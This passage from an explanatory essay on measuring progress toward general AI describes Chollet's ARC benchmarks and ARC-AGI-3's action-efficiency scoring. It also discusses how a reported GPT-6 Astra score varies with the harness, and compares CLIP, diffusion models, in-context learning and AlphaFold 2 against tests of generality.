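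Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to put the definition into practice. A typical puzzle might give examples as pairs of grids, with the second grid identical to the first except that the largest shape has turned red. The solver then has to recolour the largest shape in a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people are born with, according to one theory of child development: an understanding of objects, goal-directed action, and basic number and geometry. They don't require language or learned symbols such as arrows.

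ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, uses games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Chollet and colleagues wanted it to test exploration, planning and memory, which a static puzzle hardly requires. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions/AI actions)²

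In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person takes 10 actions and an AI takes 100, so the AI scores 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize got the lower score with a standard harness that works with any developer's model. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it plays.

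If Astra finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline, since 1/√0.627 ≈ 1.26. It may instead have matched people on most levels and failed to finish others. When it scored 99.9%, it was about as efficient as the baseline overall.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The higher score is a better guide to what OpenAI's model can do with software designed for it. The 37-point gap shows how much the result depends on the surrounding software, or harness. If a score is reported without describing the harness, readers could easily mistake the harness's contribution for a leap in the model's own ability.

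Other conditions also matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes entries that ran offline for nine hours on one GPU and were tested on hidden games from commercial models that had no such limits and were tested on public games. It also notes that the benchmark penalizes only actions, so thinking longer before each move doesn't lower a system's score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on all three versions, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than 1,000-fold.

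The score also leaves out everything the model learned before the test, even though prior knowledge and experience are essential to Chollet's definition. He wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the puzzles assume should not take such a test. Language models absorb an enormous amount of this knowledge from their training text, though no one builds it in by hand. Astra's score therefore shows that it can learn new games in few actions, but not that it learns efficiently when its training is counted.

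ARC may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that it could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model did fairly well on the first version but could do little else. The benchmark also tests learning only within a single episode. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a long sequence of related puzzles to test whether a system can remember a skill and apply it to similar problems later, as an AI working for weeks would need to.

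### The tests applied to four advances

| Test | CLIP | Diffusion models | In-context learning | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks without new training | Partly: it can classify images into new categories, but web captions had already covered most of them | Mostly no: a generator can follow new descriptions, but it still only makes images | Yes in GPT-3, which handled made-up symbol puzzles; no in small models trained on one kind of function | No: it only predicts protein structures |
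| Reuse elsewhere | Yes: image generators and language-model assistants use its encoders | Yes: researchers use the method for video, protein design and weather | Yes: TabPFN uses it for tables, and others have adapted it to time series | Limited: its geometry is specific to molecules, though a general model could run it as a tool |
| Improvement with scale | Yes: average error fell smoothly as compute rose 44-fold | Yes, with diminishing returns: each doubling of training improved image quality less | Yes: GPT-3 learned some tasks from examples that smaller versions couldn't | Unclear: laboratories had solved only about 100,000 different structures to learn from |
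| Gains that go together | Partly: it improved across many image tasks but stayed weak at counting and judging distance | Not shown: the usual scores measure only image quality | Mostly yes: examples raised the average over 42 benchmarks, but hardly helped on a few tasks | Can't be tested: it has no scores on other tasks |
| Fast learning | Mostly no: each further gain on a concept took ten times as many images | No: leading text-to-image systems trained on at least 400 million images | Yes: 10 to 100 examples were often enough, after training on 300 billion tokens | No: its design helped it learn one task from limited data, but it can't pick up another |

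Adding up the yeses would be misleading because the tests measure different things. Doing new tasks and learning quickly are properties of a trained system, while reuse and improvement with scale are mostly properties of a method. AlphaFold 2 does worst in the table, but it may have mattered more to science than the other three.

Diffusion shows that a method can be general while the systems built with it are narrow. Models can learn to remove added noise from photographs, protein structures or weather data, but one trained only on pictures of bedrooms can't forecast the weather. Chollet's definition distinguishes the process that produces a skill from the resulting program. In his example, a training procedure that can learn many games is the "intelligent system", and the finished network that plays one of them is only a "skill program".

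He also warns against crediting the program with the intelligence of the people who made it. To forecast the weather with diffusion, researchers had to decide what to add noise to, choose a network, collect the data and train a new model, so some of the method's generality came from them. An advance that spreads to ten fields because experts adapted it ten times is weaker evidence of progress toward general AI than one system that can adapt itself.

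In-context learning comes closer to this, because GPT-3 does some of the adapting when a user supplies a few examples. But in-context learning alone doesn't make a system general. Garg and colleagues' small transformers also learn from examples, yet each handles only a narrow family of functions.
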